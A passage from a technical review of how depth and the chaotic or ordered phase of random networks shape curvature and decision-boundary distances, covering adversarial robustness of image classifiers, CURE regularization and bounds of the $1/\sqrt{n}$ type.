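starting from $g^1 = q^*$ and $(k^1)^2 = 1/q^*$. The first equation is the familiar growth of a small perturbation. In the second, stretching straightens the existing bends by a factor χ, and the activation's own curvature adds new ones. Combining the two equations gives the total turning:

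$$\Big(\frac{T^l}{2\pi}\Big)^2 = 1 + \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi}\,\big(g^1 + g^2 + \dots + g^{l-1}\big).$$

Each layer thus adds turning in proportion to how far the earlier layers have stretched the curve. How the total turning behaves at large depth depends on the phase.

| Phase | Length of the curve | Local curvature | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ < 1 | shrinks as $\chi^{l/2}$ | grows as $\chi^{-l/2}$ | approaches a finite limit |
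| Edge of chaos, χ = 1 | stays constant | grows as $\sqrt{l}$ | grows as $\sqrt{l}$ |
| Chaotic, χ > 1 | grows as $\chi^{l/2}$ | settles at a fixed value | grows as $\chi^{l/2}$ |

Curvature therefore grows exponentially in chaotic networks only in the sense of total turning. Local curvature stays bounded, and the curve becomes complicated because it grows longer without straightening out. At χ = 1.2, its length and total turning both eventually grow by 9.5% per layer, doubling about every eight layers. In the ordered phase, local curvature does grow exponentially, but only because the whole loop is shrinking to a point.

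Simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer followed these equations closely. In a chaotic network, the number of bends in a curve grows with depth while their radius stays constant. The bends seem to get tighter in two- or three-dimensional plots, which Poole and colleagues attribute to projecting a high-dimensional curve into so few dimensions. The recursion requires an activation function with a second derivative, which ReLU lacks at its kink, where all its bending happens.

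The width $N$ does not appear in the recursion, which is one sense in which turning grows with depth "but not width". Poole and colleagues also proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. As θ goes once round the circle, the input to each hidden unit rises once and falls once. A tanh output can change by at most 2 each way, so the curve of $N$ outputs is at most $4N$ long, or $4\sqrt{N}$ after division by $\sqrt{N}$. (The paper prints $2\sqrt{N}$, but its general formula gives $4\sqrt{N}$.) This bound holds for any weights, trained or random, but it limits the curve's length, not its turning. For expressive power more broadly, the evidence is a simulation in which widening a one-layer random network to 10,000 units did not help it fit rapidly varying functions.

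### Pulling a flat boundary back to the input

A classifier's last step is linear, so its decision boundary is flat in the last hidden layer. The same boundary is generally curved in input space. To measure its curvature at a point, choose a direction within the boundary's tangent plane and slice the boundary along that direction and the normal. The slice is a curve with an osculating circle, as before. The direction with the largest curvature gives the first principal curvature, the largest among the directions perpendicular to it gives the second, and so on through all $n-1$ of them. They are eigenvalues of the matrix

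$$\frac{P\,\nabla^2 f\,P}{|\nabla f|},$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) and $P$ removes the component along the gradient. Because of the division by $|\nabla f|$, multiplying the last layer by ten leaves these curvatures unchanged, as it should, since no decision changes either.

Poole and colleagues have no recursion for the principal curvatures of the boundary, so they computed them in simulations. They ran an optimizer from random starting points to find inputs on the boundary, then averaged each of the four largest and four smallest (most negative) principal curvatures over those points. All eight grew exponentially in magnitude with the number of layers through which the boundary was pulled back. They claim exponential growth only for "a subset" of the principal curvatures, and eight values out of about a thousand can't support a broader claim.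 The simulations used $\sigma_w = 4$ and $\sigma_b = 0.3$ by default, which is far inside the chaotic phase. The formula for χ gives about 2.4 there, enough for ten layers to lengthen a curve 75-fold.

A rough argument connects this result to the circle. A chaotic network maps a straight line in input space to a long curve with bends of fixed radius, which can cross a flat boundary about once per bend. The distance between those crossings in input space shrinks as $\chi^{-L/2}$, so the boundary must fold on that scale.

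### Whether bending matters to an attacker

The curvature of a decision boundary does not determine its distance from an image, since a boundary can be flat and very close or wrinkled and far away. The network also need not be most sensitive at the boundary. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that sensitivity can even have a local minimum there.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples does not require curvature. A random direction is almost parallel to a flat boundary, and the cosine of its angle with the normal is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A random perturbation therefore has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest one to reach the boundary, which is the same factor that the linear explanation gives.

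Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who may search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the shortest successful perturbation in that subspace has length close to $\sqrt{n/m}\,r$, where $r$ is the distance to the boundary. They proved that the same scaling holds with high probability for a curved boundary if the curvature is at most a small constant times $m/(nr)$.

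The case $m = 1$ shows where the condition comes from. A random perturbation travels a distance of about $\sqrt{n}\,r$ almost parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature $k$ departs from its tangent plane by about $k n r^2/2$, which is small compared with $r$ only if $k$ is well below $1/(nr)$. Even slight curvature therefore matters for random noise when $n$ is large.

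The team then measured the two distances in four trained image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. For a subspace with 1% of the input dimensions, the flat-boundary formula predicts a perturbation ten times as long as the unrestricted one, and the average measured length was only 4% to 10% greater than predicted. For one of the networks, which classified photographs, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 400. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the $\sqrt{n}$ scaling to other kinds of noise, again for boundaries that are approximately flat. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise reports that in most random cross-sections the boundary of a trained network lies far from the image.

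These results favor the linear account and are evidence against applying the random-network picture directly to trained classifiers. If the boundary folded sharply towards an image in most directions, random noise would be almost as dangerous as an attack, which it is not. But random subspaces are poorly suited to finding a few strongly curved directions, because a random perturbation has only a small component along any of them.

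### Curvature in trained image classifiers

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) computed all the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 images for two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 entries. Most were close to zero, and the boundary bent appreciably in only a few directions. Different images shared these directions. From 100 training images, the team extracted 200 common curved directions, about 6.5% of the total. The boundary was also unusually curved along the leading ones near images the team had not used to find them.

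The adversarial perturbations lay disproportionately in this shared subspace:

| Kind of perturbation | Share of its length in the 200 directions, first network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Squaring these shares gives the fraction of the squared length, which is about 40% for adversarial perturbations and 6% for random ones. Noise inside the subspace also caused many more errors than equally large noise outside it. Curvature therefore indicates the directions in which a network is vulnerable. These results do not show that curvature causes the vulnerability, because a network that responds strongly to certain patterns would have both large gradients and large second derivatives along them.

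The finding does not necessarily contradict Poole and colleagues' simulations. They measured only the most extreme curvatures, so a random network's boundary could also be nearly flat in most directions. The studies also differed in their networks and boundary points. Poole and colleagues used random tanh networks deep in the chaotic phase and found boundary points from random starting points, while the other study used trained networks and boundary points next to real images.

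Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made more careful measurements on larger CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. In a normally trained network, the boundary lay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 in all of the first ten directions for about nine images in ten, and within 0.5 for every image. These are changes of 1% or 2%, since a uniform mid-grey image of this size has an ℓ2 norm of 27.7. Between the chosen directions, the boundary was usually not much farther away. The measurements fit a broad, nearby stretch of gently curving boundary and contradict the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets or behind sharp spikes of the boundary.

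Paiton and colleagues also found more curvature in the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random ones. Near an image, the boundary of the normally trained network tended to bend away from the image, which helps explain why random noise has so little effect. Fawzi and colleagues described the same bias in 2017, although a table in their paper has the signs reversed.

The exact curvature values in the earlier literature are less reliable than these patterns. Paiton and colleagues reported errors in previous formulas and derived their own from differential geometry. One published formula, which also appears in the 2017 paper, defines the projection $P$ as $I - \nabla f\,\nabla f^{T}$. That matrix is a projection only when the gradient has length 1.

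### Flattening a network on purpose

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested cause and effect by intervening. They first used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Before this training, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input were large. Twenty further passes through CIFAR-10 with attacked images greatly reduced this curvature.

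The change also showed in how attacks behaved. With pixel changes of at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, the one-step fast gradient sign method left the original network with 38.0% accuracy, and a 20-step gradient attack left it with 0.2%. After adversarial training, accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the 20-step attack. The gradient at the original image was a reliable guide to the whole neighborhood only after adversarial training, even over such small distances, which limits how literally one can take the claim that trained networks are locally linear.

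To see why curvature could matter, approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let $g$ be the length of its gradient, ν its largest curvature, and $c$ the increase in loss needed to change the decision. If the gradient points along the direction of largest curvature, the boundary distance is

$$r = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $g = c = 1$, the distance is 1 for a linear loss, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.2 for ν = 40. In general, this expression is a lower bound on the distance. The average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

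Curvature regularization (CURE) adds a penalty to the loss for the squared change in the input gradient over a short step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to two trained networks for 20 passes through the data, without training on attacked images. They then attacked the networks with 20 gradient steps and pixel changes of up to 8.

| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
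|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Flattening the loss achieved most of the robustness gain from adversarial training, but it lowered ordinary accuracy about as much or more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the gain as evidence against the view that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

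CURE kept most of its measured robustness under stronger attacks, while many other defenses from those years failed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts the attack as successful if any of them works. It lowered the two CURE results from 36.3% to 33.7% and from 41.4% to 38.5%. A standard adversarially trained network dropped by a similar amount, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Of the 49 defended networks in that evaluation, 13 lost more than ten percentage points, and eight of those lost more than thirty.

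The experiment shows that the curvature of the loss affects robustness, but not that the curvature of the decision boundary does, because a loss can curve where the boundary is flat. For example, a linear classifier $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ has a hyperplane as its boundary, but the Hessian of its logistic loss is $p(1-p)\,ww^{T}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, in the direction of the gradient. Multiplying $f$ by ten changes that eigenvalue without moving the boundary. CURE may therefore partly penalize the way the loss flattens out on confidently classified images and steepens just beyond them. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary and found that adversarial training flattens it too, most strongly near images, but the flatter boundary and the robustness are both effects of the same training, so their correlation doesn't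 show that one causes the other.

The linear and curved accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. Near-linearity in high dimension explains why an attack needs a much smaller change than random noise does. Curvature in a few directions can make the required change smaller still. Removing that curvature makes the required change larger but doesn't make the network safe, since even the flattened WideResNet misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

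Other work controls curvature through the architecture. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) considers layers that cannot increase the distance between any two signals. Its bound on the curvature of the whole network is a sum of one term per layer, so with similar layers it grows only linearly with depth. In the chaotic phase, by contrast, each layer bends a curve that earlier layers have already stretched, so curvature grows exponentially. Besides this stretching, the mean-field recursion depends on $\chi_2$, the mean squared second derivative of the activation. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activations with low curvature largely prevent a common failure of adversarial training, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues.

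## How far the decision boundary lies in the Gaussian-process limit

Finding the boundary distance from the growth factor χ also requires the size of the output and its response to a perturbation in the most effective direction. We can calculate both for an infinitely wide random network because its output and derivatives are Gaussian variables with known variances. For ReLU networks, the relative boundary distance is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension, and De Palma and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, it is rarely much smaller. For tanh networks, the distance also depends on the phase.

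### Average and maximal stretching

To first order, a network of $L$ layers multiplies a small perturbation by $J$, the product of its layers' Jacobians. The squared singular values of $J$ have mean $\chi^L$, but this mean does not determine the largest singular value, $s_{\max}$, which is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a perturbation.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution of singular values for infinitely wide networks. For ReLU units and Gaussian weights, their result for large $L$ is

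$$s_{\max}^2 \approx 2eL\,\chi^L, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

At χ = 1, twenty layers leave the squared length of a random perturbation unchanged on average, but a perturbation in the direction they amplify most becomes about 10 times longer. With 100 layers, it becomes 23 times longer.

A network has dynamical isometry when all its singular values stay close to 1, so it stretches no direction much more than any other. Deep networks with Gaussian weights cannot achieve this. Orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate a signal and rescale every direction equally, can achieve it with some activations, but not with ReLU. ReLU switches off half the units, which flattens some directions, so at χ = 1 the network must stretch others to keep the average at 1. With orthogonal weights, twenty layers have an $s_{\max}$ of about 7 for ReLU, but only 1.7 for hard tanh, a version of tanh made of straight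 lines, if 95% of the units operate on its sloping part. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) extends the property to residual networks with any activation.

The spectrum strongly affects training. Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10, all starting at χ = 1. The most isometric tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks.

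The effect of the largest singular value, $s_{\max}$, on robustness depends on the readout weights. Suppose a classifier computes a single output from the last layer with random readout weights $w$. Its input gradient is $J^T w$. Because $w$ points in a random direction, the squared length of this gradient averages over all the singular values, so it is determined by χ, with no special dependence on $s_{\max}$. As for a single linear unit, perturbing the input in the best direction changes the output about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as perturbing it in a random one, regardless of the spectrum. The largest singular value becomes important if training turns the readout toward the most stretched direction. In the 20-layer ReLU network with Gaussian weights, that could make the gradient ten times longer without changing χ.

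### From the gradient to the boundary

For a small change $r$ to the input,

$$f(x+r) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot r .$$

The decision flips where the right-hand side reaches zero. The shortest $r$ that achieves this lies along the gradient, since any perpendicular component adds length without changing the output. Its length is

$$\|r\|_2 \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

The denominator uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient when the perturbation is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the ℓ∞ norm of the gradient when the perturbation is measured in the ℓ1 norm.

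This formula is exact for a linear classifier and a heuristic for any other. If the gradient shrinks on the way to the boundary, the true distance is longer than the estimate, and if the function steepens, it can be shorter. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the formula in an attack that takes the step given by the formula, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. The point it reaches may not be the nearest one on the boundary.

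Dividing $|f(x)|$ by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of $f$ anywhere, instead of by the local gradient gives a rigorous lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) derives a lower bound on this constant for random ReLU networks that matches an earlier upper bound. For networks with nonzero biases, the upper bound in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) depends more strongly on depth than the one for networks without biases.

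### How the phase changes the distance

Let the output $f$ be a single unit of layer $L$, with variance $q^L$. If the input moves a small distance ε in some direction, each pre-activation in the first layer changes by a random amount with variance $\sigma_w^2\varepsilon^2/n$, and each later layer multiplies this variance by χ. The derivative of $f$ along any one direction therefore has variance $\sigma_w^2\chi^{L-1}/n$. Adding up $n$ perpendicular directions gives

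$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2 = \sigma_w^2\,\chi^{L-1}.$$

In a tanh network, the output settles at a typical size of $\sqrt{q^*}$, so nothing offsets the growth of the gradient. An input with entries of order 1 has length of order $\sqrt{n}$, and the relative boundary distance is

$$\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \sim \frac{\chi^{-L/2}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

up to a factor of order one that depends on the variances and varies from network to network. The estimate is valid only while the linear approximation holds. A rough argument suggests that it does hold for large $n$. Along a random line, the output of a chaotic tanh network changes substantially over a distance of about $\chi^{-L/2}$ times the length of the input, and the step to the boundary is shorter than that by another factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

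In a ReLU network without biases, the output scales with the gradient. Its variance is $\sigma_w^2\,\chi^{L-1}\|x\|_2^2/n$, so dividing the typical output by the norms of the gradient and the input cancels the weight variance and the effect of the phase, leaving a relative distance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, which implies $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$. The estimated relative distance therefore equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. In a random network the two are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

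The table gives the resulting estimates for 20-layer networks with inputs the size of an MNIST digit (784 entries) or a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072 entries). The estimates omit factors of order one.

| Random network | 784 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, χ = 0.8 | 33% | 17% |
| tanh, χ = 1 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| tanh, χ = 1.2 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ReLU without biases, any χ | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Deeper in the ordered phase, the estimate soon exceeds the length of the input itself. At χ = 0.8 and $n = 784$ this takes about 30 layers. The formula no longer means anything as a distance there, but the reason for the large number is simple: the network gives nearly every input the same label. As *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains, the biases that all inputs share dominate the part of the signal that depends on the input. Two Gaussian outputs with correlation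 $c$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$, which is only 1.4% at $c = 0.999$. Such a network is robust and useless. An attacker cannot change its answer, but neither can the content of the picture. (The biases are essential here. Without them, the signals in an ordered tanh network shrink until the network is almost linear, and the relative distance is again about $1/\sqrt{n}$.)

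Some architectures do show this kind of favoritism before any training, assigning most of a dataset to one class. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) describes this "initial guessing bias" and relates it to rising correlations between signals. The opposite extreme, the fully chaotic limit, is no more useful. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), all labelings become equally likely there, so the network in effect labels each input at random.

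Depth has a similar but milder effect in ReLU networks without biases. The correlation between two inputs approaches 1 at the rate that Hayou and colleagues derived, so the probability that they receive different labels is about $3/L$ for large $L$, or 3% at 100 layers. This effect is not visible in the gradient, because the output still varies steeply over very short distances even though it hardly varies over long ones. In very deep networks of this kind, $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore probably underestimates the distance to the decision boundary.

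### A guarantee for random networks

De Palma and colleagues replaced the heuristic with a theorem. Let $f$ be a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel $K$, and let

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f(y))^2\big]}$$

be the typical difference between its values at two inputs. Suppose that there are constants $C$ and $M$ such that, for all inputs,

$$\sqrt{K(x,x)} \ge C\,\|x\|_2, \qquad d(x,y) \le M\,C\,\|x-y\|_2 .$$

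The output must thus grow at least in proportion to the input, and it must not change too quickly relative to that growth. Then for any δ between 0 and 1, the boundary comes within an ℓ1 distance $r$ of a given input $x_0$ with probability at most δ, as long as

$$r \le \frac{\delta\sqrt{\pi}\;\|x_0\|_2}{M\big(12\sqrt{\ln 4n} + 8\ln n\,\sqrt{\ln 2n} + 2\sqrt{\pi}\big)} .$$

The constant $C$ drops out, as it should, since rescaling the output changes no decision.

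Infinitely wide random ReLU networks meet both conditions. The theorem covers almost any combination of fully connected layers, convolutional layers (which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image), skip connections and pooling (which merges neighboring positions). $M$ is 1 for a fully connected network, while for a convolutional network $M^2$ is the number of input pixels divided by the number of positions left in the last convolutional or pooling layer. Halving the image's height and width twice gives $M = 4$ and a guarantee one quarter as large.

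For an input with entries of order 1, the smallest successful perturbation has, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability, at least the following size:

| Norm | Typical size of the input | Boundary distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | $n$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| ℓ2 | $\sqrt{n}$ | constant | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

The ℓ1 result implies the others because a vector's ℓ1 norm is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times its ℓ2 norm and $n$ times its ℓ∞ norm.

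The numerical guarantee is weak. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs of equal magnitude and δ = 1/2, the formula guarantees a relative distance of only 0.017%, about 200 times less than $1/\sqrt{784}$. De Palma and colleagues note that the constants are not sharp, so the scaling with $n$ is the useful part of the result.

A second part of the theorem concerns a perturbation in one direction, fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the input can move without meeting any boundary over a distance of

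$$r = \frac{\pi\,\delta}{2M+\pi}\,\|x_0\|_2 .$$

With $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the input can move by 6% of its own length, whatever its dimension $n$. A random direction is thus safer than the worst one by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$, as with the flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues analyzed in 2016.

Neither bound depends on the variances of the weights and biases. For ReLU, this is because each layer multiplies $K(x,x)$ by a factor proportional to $\sigma_w^2$ and $d^2$ by at most the same factor. Biases add to $K(x,x)$ but cancel in the difference between two outputs, so they can't weaken the bound.

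De Palma and colleagues state that their results extend easily to other activations, but the boundary distance's independence from χ does not carry over to tanh. A tanh network has bounded output variance, so it cannot satisfy the first condition for arbitrarily large inputs. The proof needs the conditions only near $x_0$, so a local version would work. In the chaotic phase, however, $d$ grows with depth while $K$ stays fixed, so $M$ grows as $\chi^{L/2}$ and reintroduces the factor $\chi^{-L/2}$ from the heuristic. The distance scales with input dimension in the same way for both activations, but it depends on χ only for tanh.

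### How the proof works

The proof begins by fixing the output at the input in question, $f(x_0) = a$, with $a$ positive. Given this value, the output at a nearby input $x$ has the mean

$$a\,\frac{K(x,x_0)}{K(x_0,x_0)}$$

plus a Gaussian fluctuation with mean zero. Within an ℓ1 distance $r$ of $x_0$, the two conditions keep the conditional mean above $a(1 - Mr/\|x_0\|_2)$ and the standard deviation of the fluctuation below $MCr$. The boundary can enter this region only if the fluctuation cancels the mean somewhere.

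That is unlikely at a single point, but the attacker can choose among the infinitely many points in the region. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected maximum of a Gaussian process over a region in terms of the number of small balls needed to cover the region. Here the bound is $MCr$ times a factor that grows only as $(\ln n)^{3/2}$. The factor grows this slowly because an ℓ1 ball has only $2n$ corners, and a linear function reaches its maximum at one of them. Over an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, the maximum would grow as $\sqrt{n}$.

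The Borell–TIS inequality then implies that the maximum exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation in the region. The boundary is therefore likely to be close only if $a$ is at most about $MCr(\ln n)^{3/2}$.

The last step averages over $a$, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at least $C\|x_0\|_2$. The probability that $a$ is this close to zero is at most of order $Mr(\ln n)^{3/2}/\|x_0\|_2$. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for $r$ gives the theorem, apart from the constants. The result for a single direction uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a Gaussian process along a line.

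The proof also shows that the vulnerable inputs are those that happen to lie near the network's decision boundary, where $|f(x_0)|$ is small. The density of a Gaussian is almost flat near zero, so the fraction of inputs within a distance $r$ of the boundary should grow in proportion to $r$.

### Upper limits from geometry

A lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary does not limit how far away the boundary can be. Four papers from 2018 give upper bounds, which hold for any classifier, random or trained, but require assumptions about the data.

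The common idea is concentration of measure. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies close to any given equator, so almost every point is in or near any given half-sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the same is true of any region that covers half of the sphere, because a half-sphere has the fewest points near it of any region that size. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applied this to classifiers. If a class's examples are spread evenly over half of a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, and a classifier assigns that class to at most half of the sphere, the paper's formula implies that at least 97% of the examples are either misclassified or within a distance of 0.1 of a point with a different label.

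*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows how the error rate limits the distance to the decision boundary. The task was to distinguish two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in $n = 500$ dimensions. If a model classifies a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and doubling that distance requires an error rate below two in a million. Three kinds of trained network came close to this limit. One ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on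 that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The limit does not apply to a model without errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network with quadratic units on unlimited training data. It learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalized the argument to a large family of distributions. For example, if the $n$ entries of an input are independent, an attacker can cause an error by changing only about $\sqrt{n}$ of them, provided the classifier's original error rate is not extremely small.

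In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a smooth generator produces the images from $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. If the generator never increases distances and no class contains more than half of the images, at least 80% of images have an adversarial perturbation of length 2 or less. A typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$. Here $d$ is the number of independent factors behind the images, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

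De Palma and colleagues note that their lower bound matches these upper bounds, and conclude that $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the universal scaling of adversarial perturbations. This is a reasonable description of random networks, at least those shallow enough to output both labels. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) obtains adversarial examples directly for random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width.

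The shrinking of the relative boundary distance as inputs are added is a property of random networks, not of classification in general, as a thought experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows. They imagine replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. The number of inputs grows by a factor of $b^2$, so a random network's relative boundary distance shrinks by a factor of $b$. But the digits are no harder to tell apart, and Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best achievable ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of $b$. The image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so the best relative distance stays the same. A classifier can reach it by averaging each block first, whereas a random network gives every copy of a pixel its own independent weight.

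Experiments agreed with this. Ordinary training produced networks that were much more fragile on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, the distances doubled each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The extra fragility at high resolution therefore came from ordinary training, not from a limit set by the data. Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs) with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 inputs). Although the dimensions are almost equal, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which fill more of the input space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is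 impossible.

### Experiments on random and trained networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the predicted scaling on random ReLU networks of finite width, including residual, convolutional and fully connected ones. For each input size $n$, they drew 200 random networks and attacked each at 10 random inputs. They used several attack methods for each norm and kept the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The median size of this perturbation grew as $\sqrt{n}$ in the ℓ1 norm, stayed constant in ℓ2 and fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in ℓ∞. These results agreed well with the theory once $n$ reached about 100.

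An attack can only overestimate the boundary distance, so there may be closer boundary points that every method missed. All the networks used He initialization, so the experiments did not test whether the weight variance matters.

The team then trained a residual network on two yes-or-no tasks. On MNIST it classified digits as odd or even, with 99.4% test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it separated airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from the other five classes, with 82.5% test accuracy. They trained 250 networks and attacked each on 20 images, measuring distances in the ℓ1 norm.

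Training on MNIST brought the boundary closer to images of random noise but made little difference for real digits. Training on CIFAR-10 reduced the distance to the boundary by a factor of roughly three for both real photographs and noise. For random noise, the fraction of images within a given distance of the boundary grew linearly with that distance over most of the range, as the theory predicts. The same held for real images, except at the extremes. Few real images lay very close to the boundary, because the trained networks classified most of them with high confidence.

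De Palma and colleagues read this as broad support for the theory, since training did not change the order of magnitude of the distance. The result is less impressive as a test, because the theory does not predict the effect of training. Going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 quadruples the input dimension, which should halve the relative distance from 3.6% to 1.8%. Training on CIFAR-10 had a larger effect than this halving.

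Older measurements with the DeepFool attack allow a comparison over a wider range of dimensions. They cover two trained networks per dataset, and the datasets include ImageNet.

| Dataset | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Average relative distance, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6% | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| ImageNet | about 0.25% | 0.19% and 0.27% |

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 values are surprisingly close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, given that the theory leaves out factors of order one and ignores training. But from MNIST to ImageNet, the measured distances fall by a factor of at least 40, while $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls by only a factor of 14. The datasets differ in much more than dimension, and the comparison with enlarged digits suggests that the variety of the images accounts for part of the gap.

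De Palma and colleagues offer several explanations for the contrast between their two datasets. MNIST digits share a black background and fill the frame in much the same way, so it may be easier for a network to place them far from the boundary. CIFAR-10 photographs vary in background, scale and viewing angle. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, and may have relied on noise-like patterns that a small perturbation can erase. No experiment has tested these explanations by varying one factor at a time.

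### The Bayesian argument

Another of their explanations is that gradient descent may produce less robust networks than Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over functions (the prior) and conditions it on the training labels to obtain the posterior. The guarantee for random networks can still hold for a classifier drawn from this posterior.

Suppose the true function is drawn from the same random-network prior that the learner uses. The training labels are this function's values at the training inputs, and the learner draws a classifier from the posterior given those labels. Averaging the posterior over all possible label sets, weighted by their probability, gives back the prior. On average over label sets, the trained classifier therefore has exactly the same distribution as an untrained random network, and the same probability of a decision boundary within any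 given distance. This holds for any choice of training inputs.

The argument is correct, but it depends entirely on the assumption that a random network generated the labels, whereas people label digits and animals by what the pictures show. The posterior for one particular set of labels can also differ greatly from the average. The actual robustness of Bayesian networks therefore has to be measured experimentally.

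De Palma and colleagues conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for networks trained by gradient descent, because very wide networks also behave like Gaussian processes during training. They expect it to require labels that look typical of the random network at initialization. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a network that learns different labels for two nearly identical training images must put a boundary between them, whatever the input dimension.

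## Why one gradient step fools a random network

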